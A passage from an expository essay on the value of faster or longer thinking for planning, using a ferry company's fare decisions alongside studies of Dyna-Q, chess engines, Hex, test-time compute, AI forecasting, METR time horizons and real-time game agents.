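The value of the next situation is the highest *Q* among the actions available there. The number β sets the size of the correction, and γ, usually a little below one, makes distant rewards count for less. Over many steps, these corrections carry the value of a goal back to the actions that lead towards it.

Sutton tested another version, which stores the policy separately, in a maze on a grid of 54 squares. The system started with no knowledge of the maze and received a reward only on reaching the goal. He gave it 0, 10 or 100 simulated steps for each real one and averaged the results over 100 runs. With 100 simulated steps, it had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. With none, it learned only one more step of the route on each trip, starting at the goal and working back. Halfway through the second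 trip, the system with no simulated steps had learned only the last step, while the one with 100 had already learned most of the way.

The ferry company gets only one set of real results a week, so this kind of practice could help it learn more from each. It would also have its answers ready. Sutton writes in *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning and Reacting* that Dyna does no planning between perceiving a situation and acting on it. It plans beforehand, so the policy can supply the action at once.

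Sutton also changed the maze after the systems had learned it, to test them with an outdated model. When he blocked the short path and opened a longer one, Dyna-Q found the detour after about 800 steps. The version with a separate policy earned almost no further reward during the 2,000 steps he measured. In another test, he opened a shortcut and left the old path clear. Only a version of Dyna-Q with a bonus for actions it had not tried recently found the shortcut. That version did slightly worse while the maze stayed the same, because it kept using real moves to check for changes.

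A planner can therefore practise endlessly on a model without discovering that the world has become more favourable. If the ferry company's model predicts that the rival always matches a cut, the company will never cut its fares, so it will never learn that the rival has stopped matching. Sutton's mazes were small enough for the system to visit every square, and it always knew where it was, but a company can't experience every situation that could arise in a market or always know which one it is in.

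### Replanning when news arrives

When the rival announces its fares, the company can still use some of what it has worked out. Many game programs use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible moves from rollouts. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) note in *Selecting Computations* that many successful programs of this kind reuse earlier rollouts that passed through the position the game has now reached. Suppose the company ran 10,000 rollouts with a 40% chance that the rival would match. The rival matches in about 4,000 of them, so if it does match, the company can keep those and discard the rest.

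How much it has to redo depends on what the news changes. Suppose the company learns before publishing its fares that the rival matches cuts 70% of the time. It can keep the average result for each reply and combine them again with the new probability:

0.3 × £60,000 − 0.7 × £40,000 = −£10,000

That takes seconds and reverses the decision. But if the company learns that a bridge will open beside the route in June, every simulated season that assumed passengers had no other way across is wrong, and the company has to change the model and rerun the simulations. It can keep work that doesn't depend on passenger numbers, such as its estimate of fuel costs, if it recorded which assumptions each conclusion relied on.

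A fast planner can start again more often because it takes less time to redo the work. At one rollout a minute, the system can run 400 new rollouts in less than seven hours. The analyst would need almost four weeks without a break, during which the rival would meet several more times.

### When to stop thinking

To use whatever time it has, a planner needs a method that can stop at any moment and still give an answer. Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, named such methods *anytime algorithms*. Their example is a robot that sorts objects on a conveyor belt. It has to classify each object after it comes into view and before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot analyses the image, the more likely it is to be right, but a correct answer is useless once the object has gone past. An anytime algorithm improves its current best answer as time passes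 and can pause and resume with little overhead. A method that gives no answer until it has finished does badly when the available time varies.

A company loses almost nothing by waiting when no move is due. If the ferry company can't publish its fares before Monday, deciding on the Tuesday before earns no more than deciding on Sunday, and it can use the extra days to improve its decision. It must leave time to carry the decision out, so if it needs a day to update its website and brief its staff, it has to decide by Sunday.

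Even then, computation can take resources from other work. The manual for the chess program Fritz, ChessBase's *Permanent brain*, notes that when two engines in a match share resources, one engine's pondering slows down the engine whose turn it is. The company's processors could likewise be working on something else. When several decisions are pending and extra time on each brings diminishing returns, Dean and Boddy's solution is to give the next slice of time to whichever decision will improve the result most.

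Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this idea into a general stopping rule. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines their *value of computation* as the expected improvement in the decision from doing a computation and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost. The planner should do the most valuable computation and act when none has a positive value. Tuisov stresses that a computation has value only if it could change the choice. The company may be very unsure how stormy the summer will be, but if storms affect both fare options equally, a better forecast won't help it choose.

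The fare decision shows how quickly this value can disappear. Suppose the company had no prior view of the average gain from cutting the fare, and the estimate stays at £20,000 as the rollouts accumulate. Further rollouts are worth at most the average loss they would prevent by showing that the company should hold the fare. That maximum is *s* × [φ(*z*) − *z* × (1 − Φ(*z*))], where *s* is the standard error, *z* is £20,000 ÷ *s*, φ(*z*) is the height of the standard normal curve at *z*, and Φ(*z*) is the area under the curve to the left of *z*.

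| Rollouts so far | Standard error | Chance that the model's true average favours holding | Most that further rollouts could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | £20,000 | 16% | £1,670 |
| 100 | £10,000 | 2.3% | £85 |
| 400 | £5,000 | 0.003% | 4p |

If each rollout costs 5p in computing, the company should stop at 400, although it has time for 10,000. It would do better to find out more about the rival. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the rival matches 70% of cuts rather than 40%. Cutting would lose £10,000 if the rate were 70%, so finding out which rate is right is worth about £3,300. Reading how the rival responded to earlier cuts might settle this, or at least narrow it down.

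The planner also shouldn't judge its next rollout in isolation. After 25 rollouts, one more would have to show a loss of over £500,000 to turn the average negative, so it is worth practically nothing, but another 75 together are worth about £1,070. Hay and colleagues show that, for this reason, a rule that considers only the next computation tends to stop too early. They also prove that under the best policy, the expected number of further computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation.

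The company should stop running rollouts much sooner if waiting loses it money. Suppose it can publish new fares at any time, and passengers will make all their bookings over the next 100 hours. Each hour of waiting loses a hundredth of the expected £20,000, or £200, so a one-minute rollout costs about £3.33. After 25 rollouts, the next 75 cost £250 and are worth £1,070, so the company should run them. After 100, it should publish, because more than about 25 further rollouts would cost more than the £85 they could possibly be worth, and fewer would almost certainly not change its decision.

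The human analyst, with the same 25 results, would lose about £333 in bookings for each further rollout and should act at once. When delay causes losses, the faster thinker can check things that the slower one has to leave unchecked. When waiting causes no loss until a deadline, speed helps only if the slower thinker would run out of time before running out of useful things to examine.

Hay and colleagues tested a stopping rule of this kind in Go on a small board. They modified the program Pachi to stop simulating when another simulated game was worth too little, and to save the unused simulations for later moves. They also changed how it chose its first move in each simulation. With 10,000 simulated games allowed per move, the modified program won 64% of its games against the original. Part of that gain came from choosing simulations better, not from stopping early. The ferry company can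 also save computing costs by stopping early, but it can't save time left over on Tuesday for the following week.

A planner rarely knows in advance how fast its answer will improve. Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein proposed predicting this from the algorithm's progress on the current problem, so that the system doesn't first need to measure its performance on many similar problems.

The information behind a plan can also go out of date while the planner is still working. Dean and Boddy treat when to collect data as part of the decision, because data gathered later are fresher but leave less time to think. If the ferry company expects a surge of bookings on Friday, it may do better to wait for Friday's figures and plan over the weekend than to spend all week refining a plan based on Monday's. A fast system gives up less by waiting, because it can still do a lot of thinking in two days.

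## How much each further unit of thinking buys

A hundred times as many simulated seasons made the ferry company's estimate only ten times as precise. That rate follows from the statistics of averaging, but there is no formula for thinking in general. The only way to find the rate for other kinds of thinking is to give the same player, model or forecaster more time and measure the improvement.

### Chess engines with more time

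Chess is easy to measure because a program can play a copy of itself that has longer to think. Players compare strength in *Elo* points. If one player's rating is *D* points higher, its expected score, with a draw counting as half a win, is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>−*D*/400</sup>)

A lead of 38 points means scoring about 55%, and a lead of 100 points about 64%.

In October 2021, a computer-chess site published rebel13.nl's *time odds matches*, a report on 35,750 games. It matched 11 engines against themselves. One copy averaged one second a move and the other two seconds, and later matches doubled both times until the copies had eight and sixteen seconds. These are the points that five of the engines gained from each doubling:

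| Seconds per move | Stockfish 14 | Dragon 2.5 | Stockfish 11 | Clover 2.4 | Fruit 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | 38 | 52 | 88 | 112 | 121 |
| From 2 to 4 | 35 | 43 | 81 | 98 | 114 |
| From 4 to 8 | 15 | 35 | 74 | 87 | 124 |
| From 8 to 16 | 24 | 24 | 54 | 64 | 112 |
| Approximate rating | 3700 | 3650 | 3500 | 3200 | 2700 |

Most chess engines gained less from each doubling of thinking time than from the one before, and the strongest engines gained least. Stockfish 14 scored 66.8% when it had sixteen seconds a move and its opponent had one.

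Part of this decline comes from the rules of chess, which allow draws. In the match between one and two seconds, 84% of Stockfish 14's games were drawn. The copy with more time won about 13% and lost less than 3%, so it won five times as often as it lost. In *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Uri Blass claims that doubling the speed once added about 70 points and now adds almost none for top engines. He gives no measurements, but he raises the useful question of whether engines would gain more in Go, or in chess with rules that prevent draws. In any contest where competent defence is enough to avoid losing, extra foresight leads to a win only when the opponent makes a mistake.

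The same figures give a rough estimate of how much more time a weaker engine needs to match a stronger one. Stockfish 11 is about 200 points weaker than Stockfish 14 and would need two or three doublings to catch up, or five to eight times as long per move. Fruit is about 1,000 points weaker and would need more than 350 times as long, even if every doubling kept adding 118 points, its average in these matches. Both estimates are probably too low, because matches between copies of one engine tend to overstate how much it would gain against other opponents.

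### Trading training for search

A program can also get stronger by training more before the game. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much training would replace a given amount of thinking during play. He used Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. An existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, so Jones could measure how far each network fell short of perfect play.

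He then took networks trained on the largest board and let them examine between 1 and 512 positions before each move. As the search grew, each network's strength rose slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. Comparing networks with different amounts of training, he found that ten times as much training could replace about fifteen times as much search. At that rate, searching *r* times as much as a rival is worth about *r*<sup>0.85</sup> times as much training, so searching 50 times as much is worth about 28 times as much training.

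Jones had expected thinking during play to need much less compute than training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) reanalyses his results for one kind of network. This network always searched 64 positions in training and only the search during play varied, so longer thinking alone produced the gain. A curve fitted to part of the data accurately predicted the rest.

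Jones also found that a player needs about twice its opponent's training compute to win two-thirds of their games. He noticed that a very simple model gives the same result: each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with *r* times as much compute then wins *r* ÷ (*r* + 1) of the games, which is 67% for *r* = 2 and 98% for *r* = 50. Jones acknowledges that the match may be a coincidence. In the model there is always a higher number to find, so extra compute never stops helping. But Hex has perfect play, which no amount of thinking can improve on, and Stockfish 14 draws most of its games against a copy with twice its time. Anyone who forecasts that a mind 50 times faster would almost always beat its human rivals is assuming that their contest is more like drawing random numbers than like Hex or chess.

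### Language models that reason for longer

*Test-time compute* is the computation a system uses on a problem when someone poses it, rather than in training. A language model uses it mostly by writing out its reasoning before it answers. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates that, without written reasoning, OpenAI's model succeeds half the time on tasks that take people 15 to 40 minutes, though the true figure could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. With reasoning and tools, the same model can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to a report in *The Information* relayed by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Forty hours is 80 times as long as half an hour. The gain from the extra computation is large, but 80 is only a rough guide to its size, because the two figures come from different sets of tasks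 and tools account for some of the difference.

Letting a model reason for longer doesn't always improve its answer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tracked models' accuracy as their reasoning grew longer. The models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic benchmarks, so the researchers built five main tasks meant to expose failures and added 15 safety-related tasks from earlier work. In some cases, longer reasoning made the answers worse. The researchers counted a change in accuracy as a trend only if it exceeded two percentage points and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. Because they were looking for failures, their result doesn't show how common the problem is, but good results on ordinary benchmarks don't rule it out.

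Training affects where the gains stop. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) tested models that answer questions about sound. An untrained model's accuracy collapsed when it reasoned for longer, and a model with ordinary reinforcement learning gave erratic results with no clear benefit. After training that rewarded good reasoning steps, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1%, which the model reached after 35 to 40 tokens, or about 0.7 seconds at 54 tokens a second. A week of further reasoning would not have improved its answer. Planning a season's fares surely takes more than 40 tokens, and later models may keep improving for longer than those of 2025, but planning also has a point beyond which more thinking time adds nothing.

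A model can also use spare time to try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a reliable check picks out a success, then the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. At *p* = 50%, five attempts give 97%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that misunderstands a task tends to misunderstand it every time. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reports in its tracker *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance on each task in that mixed group is 50%, five attempts raise its overall success rate from 50% to about 66%, rather than 97%.

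Without a way to check answers, making more attempts can reduce accuracy. Suppose that on a single attempt a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and scattered wrong answers otherwise. If the model makes a thousand attempts and chooses the most common answer, it will almost certainly be wrong.

### Forecasting real events

Forecasting is the closest thing to foresight that researchers measure. Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting competitions, reported in February that its professional forecasters still beat AI models. It projected that AI would overtake its wider community of users by April and the professionals by mid-2027. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also took second and fifth place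 among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of Brent crude and whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres.

The human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, and the Cup covers only about four months, so it doesn't test forecasts over several years. Entrants also do best by staying closest to the truth for longest, so a program that updates its forecasts whenever there is news can outscore an equally shrewd person who checks once a week. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes such wins as more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's July analysis is stronger evidence. It found AI systems statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on the institute's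 own benchmark, ForecastBench.

The Cup compares whole systems that differ in their models, data and methods, so it is hard to tell how much of this success comes from longer thinking. Some systems use models from several companies to research parts of a question and debate the answer. Mantic, a British startup, feeds its system data from behind paywalls. Developers can also test a system on past events, giving it only the information available beforehand, and adjust its instructions based on how well it predicts them. These extras may not be decisive. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning system, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars, and he beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

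Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. Most of those systems take a general model and lead it through a longer research process. If the estimate is right, the added research, data and debate together improve forecasts about as much as six months of progress in the underlying models. A tester could separate their effects by giving one model the same questions and documents and varying only how long it reasons, then holding the reasoning time constant and varying the documents or the number of attempts.

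The time saved on each forecast is much clearer. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from a team of top human forecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, while the startup FutureSearch takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars. *Tetlock Among the Machines* estimates that a language model does in half an hour the research that would take its author a week. For a 40-hour week, that is 80 times faster, provided the research is equally good. The author has an interest in the technology, and his estimate isn't based on timed work.

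He also argues that speed should improve accuracy. People often rely on judgement because a proper analysis would take too long, whereas a fast system can look up how often similar things have happened for almost every part of a question. For one Metaculus question, Preseen's system read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's electoral board, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. Within two minutes FutureSearch had sent out three subagents and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it put the chance at 7%. If most of the benefit comes from reading, further thinking will help little once the system has read everything relevant, and a fast system will reach that point early.

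Planning also requires conditional forecasts, which the standard questions don't cover. The ferry company wants to know whether its rival will cut fares this season, but also what the rival will do *if* the company cuts its own. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions. Experts there expected gradual improvement and thought that AIs were still behind the best human forecasters on them.

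Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose a company has usually cut its fares when demand was weak. A forecaster who learns of a new cut will correctly predict poor sales, because the cut is a sign of weak demand. That doesn't mean a cut would *cause* poor sales. A planner needs to know what effect a cut would have, and a high place in the Metaculus Cup doesn't prove that a system can predict that.

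### Looking too far ahead with a wrong model

More rollouts repeat a model's errors, and longer rollouts can make them worse. Suppose the ferry company has to choose between timetables A and B for the next ten weeks. Switching to A costs £2,000 in the first week but earns £3,000 more than B in each of the other nine, a total gain of £25,000. The company doesn't know this and relies on a model to predict each week's difference. The model's typical error is £1,000 in the first week and doubles every week, because each prediction builds on the mistakes in the one before.

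The company adds up the predicted differences for as many weeks as it chooses and picks A if the total is positive. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, its chance of choosing correctly is Φ(*M* ÷ *S*). Here *M* is the true total for those weeks, *S* is the square root of the sum of the squared typical errors, and Φ is again the area under the normal curve.

| Weeks examined | Chance of choosing A if errors double each week | If errors grow by half each week |
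|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 67% | 71% |
| 3 | 81% | 92% |
| 4 | 78% | 94% |
| 6 | 64% | 90% |
| 10 | 52% | 69% |

Looking only one week ahead is a mistake because the company sees the cost of switching and none of the benefit. If the model's errors double each week, the company does best by looking three weeks ahead. If it looks at all ten weeks, its choice is no better than chance, because the errors in the later weeks are much larger than the £25,000 it is trying to detect. With 50 weeks of thinking available, it could simulate the whole season in great detail and still choose worse than if it had stopped at week three. A better model, whose errors grow by only half each week, makes it worth looking four weeks ahead.

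Nan Jiang and colleagues analysed this trade-off in 2015 for planners that learn their model from limited data. They varied the discount factor, the number γ in Sutton's Dyna, which controls how much distant rewards count. When data were scarce, a planner that gave distant rewards less weight often collected more reward in the long run than one that gave them their full value. With more data, planners did better by looking further ahead. Jiang and colleagues compared this to overfitting, in which a statistical model fits noise in its data. A planner that looks further ahead has more policies to choose between, so it is more likely to choose one that looks best only because its model is wrong.

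A planner that knew how unreliable each week's prediction was could give the later weeks less weight, and then looking further ahead would do no harm. But to learn how unreliable the predictions were, it would have to compare its earlier ones with what happened.

### Reliability on long tasks

A thinker can also fail to use its time because it makes a serious mistake before it finishes. METR's *time horizon* measures how long a task can be before an AI becomes unreliable. METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI systems. For each system, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives an even chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it gives 80%. A curve of this kind has the form:

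chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

where *t* is the time people take, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how sharply success falls. If *k* is 1, a system with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of 10 hours.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, the best systems had reached the longest tasks in the set. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that task set.

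METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), includes much longer tasks. The week-long tasks that Faisal mentions come from this update. He gives no success rate, but METR's headline figures usually refer to the 50% horizon. He also reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. Such numbers depend considerably on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) changed its task set in January, its horizon estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4.

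Success rates are lower in ordinary work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that from March to October, the share of internal research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The success rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

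In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in a real company because they favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark.

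All of these lengths are far shorter than the thinking budget of a system that runs at 50 times human speed and faces a rival who meets weekly:

| Quantity | Human working time |
|---|---|
| Thinking budget for one week at *r* = 50 | 8,400 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks, probably at 50% success (Faisal) | about 40 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks, 80% success (Naam) | 4 hours |
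| OpenAI's agents on internal research, 46% success (OpenAI) | 2 to 4 hours |
| OpenAI's agents on internal research, 80% success, adjusted (Naam) | 16 minutes |
| Google's agents on internal work, 80% success (Naam) | 9 minutes |

The budget is about 210 times as long as the week-long tasks. On the curve above, with *k* = 1, a system with a 40-hour horizon would have a 0.5% chance of completing a single task that filled the budget. Horizons would have to double between seven and eight more times to reach that length, which would take a little over two years at 3.6 months per doubling. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond the tasks anyone has tested.

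Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs using a model in which difficulty could rise unevenly with human time. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AIs than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

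A system with a short horizon can still use a long budget on many short tasks. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The ferry company's 10,000 rollouts, each equivalent to 100 minutes of an analyst's work, are similar. A system with a horizon of a few hours could do them, as long as its failures didn't bias the average. The horizon matters when each step depends on the last, as in a plan whose later stages assume the earlier ones were right.

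For those plans, the value of more thinking depends a lot on whether the system can catch its own mistakes. Suppose a plan has 50 stages, each equal to a week of human work, and the system gets each stage right half the time. If it notices every failure and each new attempt has the same chance of success, finishing the plan will take an average of about 100 weeks' worth of thinking. If it never notices, the chance that all 50 stages are right is less than one in 10<sup>15</sup>. And if some stages are like the tasks on which GPT-5 always failed, the system won't complete them however many times it tries.

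METR's figures also come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The people it timed were new to each task, so they took longer than someone who already knew the project would. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. In its earlier studies, AI agents did worse on messier tasks.

METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of them. In one, models designed new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning has brought the largest gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer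 can check the answer, and developers find it harder to apply when success is vague or slow to appear. The ferry company has the same difficulty with its fares, because on Sunday night it cannot test whether its plan for the season is good.

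## Experiments in which the world moves while the agent thinks

The chess positions and software tasks in those measurements stayed the same until the engine or model answered, but the ferry company's rival won't wait. Researchers have built games that continue while a language model reasons, to find out what speed is worth when the situation keeps changing.

### Counting time in tokens

Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, had language models play three simple games that advance one step each time the model has generated a fixed number of tokens. If the model hasn't chosen an action by then, the game applies a default, such as carrying on in the same direction.

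The thinking budget here is the number of tokens per step rather than a number of human hours. Raising it from 4,000 to 32,000 is equivalent to making the agent write eight times as fast while the world moves at the same pace. The model and the game stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the extra time.

Counting tokens also keeps differences in hardware out of the results. On DeepSeek's own service, running time rose almost perfectly in line with the number of tokens, at about 0.047 seconds per token. At that rate, a game step of 8,000 tokens lasts just over six minutes. At GPT-5.6 Sol's top speed of 750 tokens a second, it would last about 11 seconds.

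In Freeway, the player crosses eight lanes of traffic and returns to the start after every collision. In Snake, the player steers a growing snake towards apples that soon vanish, and loses if it hits a wall, an obstacle or itself. In Overcooked, the player makes soup with a scripted partner. Each game lasts at most 100 steps, and scores range from 0 to 1.

### Planning agents and reactive agents

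Wen and colleagues built three kinds of agent from DeepSeek's models. The planning agent uses R1, which reasons at length and may take several steps to produce a sequence of moves. The reactive agent uses V3, which does no extended reasoning, and it always answers within one step. AgileThinker runs both models at once. These are their average scores over the three games at medium difficulty:

| Tokens per step | Reactive | Planning | AgileThinker |
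|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

With eight times as long to think, the planning agent goes from almost complete failure to near the top score. This is direct evidence that faster thinking can improve play, but most of the gain comes from the doubling from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens. A plan is of little use if the situation changes before the agent finishes it, and when the planner can't finish in time, it does far worse than the agent that hardly thinks at all. Once it can finish in time, more speed adds much less.

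The threshold also depends on the game. In Overcooked, the planning agent's score rose from 0.09 to 1.00 when its budget increased from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens. In Snake, it scored 0.40 with 16,000 tokens and 0.96 with 32,000.

The reactive agent doesn't use a larger budget, so it gains nothing from one. With 8,000 tokens per step, it scored 0.89 on easy versions of the games and 0.15 on hard ones, while AgileThinker fell only from 0.88 to 0.50. In one game of Snake, for example, the reactive agent went for the nearest apple and entered a dead end, where it crashed three steps later. R1 had worked out that this apple was a trap and that the snake could safely wait, but it was still reasoning when the snake had to turn.

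Forcing R1 to answer sooner didn't solve the problem. When Wen and colleagues cut off its reasoning at 4,000 tokens, its average score was 0.01, because the interrupted reasoning usually produced no move.

### Running two threads at once

AgileThinker's planning thread reasons continuously about the situation as it was when the thread began. Towards the end of each step, the reactive thread starts, reads the current situation and whatever the planning thread has written so far, and picks a move. Its instructions describe the unfinished plan as a strategic reference that may no longer fit the situation. In the Snake game, this was enough for the reactive thread to turn away from the trap and towards a safer apple.

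The reactive thread needs enough time to use the plan, but if it starts too early, it may choose its move before the planning thread has written anything useful. With 8,000 tokens per step, the best allowance for the reactive thread was about 5,000 tokens in Freeway and 2,000 in the other games.

Two models running side by side also do more computation than one. To check whether this explained the result, Wen and colleagues made the models take turns, so together they generated no more tokens than a single agent. AgileThinker's score fell from 0.84 to 0.72 in Freeway and from 0.92 to 0.85 in Overcooked, and rose slightly in Snake. It still beat both single agents in every game, so most of its advantage came from dividing the work.

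AgileThinker's advantage is largest at intermediate speeds. In a repeat on hard games with a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, it averaged a score of 0.74 with 16,000 tokens per step, compared with 0.44 for the planning agent alone and 0.42 for the reactive agent alone. It did slightly worse than the reactive agent with 4,000 tokens per step, and slightly worse than the planning agent with 32,000, which was enough for the planning agent to act in time on its own.

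Wen and colleagues also had R1 write its plan as a short program that chooses a move in any situation, much like one of Sutton's policies. With 32,000 tokens per step, these programs scored 0.94 in Freeway, where a simple search finds the best route, but only 0.21 in Snake. One Snake program searched just five moves ahead, too few to detect some traps.

### Stale state

If an agent takes several steps to plan, the situation changes in the meantime and the agent reasons from an out-of-date picture, called *stale state*. Boyd wanted his adversaries to reason from an out-of-date picture too. In one game, the snake kept moving while the agent planned, and the agent, unaware of this, steered it into a wall.

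When an agent thinks faster, its information is less out of date by the time it acts, because less has happened in the meantime. An agent can also get new information while it is still reasoning. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, add each new observation to the model's context as soon as the game produces it, whereas a model usually sees nothing new until it has acted. In Frogger, a road-crossing game much like Freeway, this means the model can change its move if a car appears while it is reasoning.

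*LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) describes a way to do this without further training. In one test, models were able to use a missing detail or a correction that they received partway through solving a maths problem. They did somewhat less well when a picture changed, partly because they had often answered before the change.

### A slowed-down StarCraft player

In an informal test in 2024, an experimenter had GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model, play StarCraft II, a war game in which both sides build bases and armies at the same time. The model normally took about six seconds to respond. The experimenter added delays of up to five times that length and ran ten games at each setting against the game's weakest built-in opponent.

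| Added delay | 0% | 100% | 200% | 300% | 400% | 500% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins out of 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 |

The model issued its orders in batches, which the game carried out one by one, so it could take three times as long as usual and still win almost every game. When it took longer than that, its results collapsed. In one losing game, it correctly described the enemy's attack and proposed sensible defences, but responded too slowly as the attack developed. Ten games per setting are too few to show exactly how long a delay causes the drop, but a fall from ten wins to none is very unlikely to be chance.

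Gwern objected that the slowed-down model played worse than it had to. A player that can give orders only every half-minute should build defences that fire automatically and concentrate on its economy and long-term strategy. Nobody had trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to play that way, so some of its losses may have come from inexperience at that pace. Gwern compared this to taking away Stockfish's queen, which leaves the program in positions it never trained on. He suggested training agents from scratch at many speeds, in a much simpler game.

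The experimenter replied that a future model might reason its way to a better strategy without such training. But if Gwern is right, his objection also applies to an agent that suddenly becomes 50 times faster, because it may not know how to use the extra time.

### Training under time pressure

Schneider and colleagues tested how much of this skill an agent can learn. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on three versions each of Frogger and Snake, and kept a fourth version of each game for testing. Their steps lasted 50 to 400 tokens, much shorter than those of Wen and colleagues.

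Their method makes three changes to ordinary training. The game keeps moving while the model reasons, new observations arrive during the reasoning, and the pace increases gradually. Training starts at 1,600 tokens per step. After every 40 of the 640 rounds of training, the step shrinks by a constant factor, which for a final step of 50 tokens is:

(50 ÷ 1,600)<sup>40/640</sup> ≈ 0.81

To separate the effects, Schneider and colleagues added the changes one at a time in Snake. The table gives the share of the available reward that each agent earned:

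| Training | Familiar tasks, 200 tokens | 100 | 50 | New task, 200 tokens | 100 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Game keeps moving | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| + observations during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| + gradual increase in pace | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

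With 50 tokens per step, training in a moving game raised the score on familiar tasks from 0.02 to 0.55. Giving the conventionally trained model four times as long raised it only to 0.16. These results support Gwern's objection, since practice removed much of the apparent disadvantage of being slow.

Fresh observations helped most when the agent had 200 tokens per step, perhaps because it then had enough time to use them. The gradual increase in pace helped most at the faster settings on familiar tasks. On the new task with 50 tokens, the gradual increase added only 0.03, so less of what the agent had learned carried over under the greatest time pressure.

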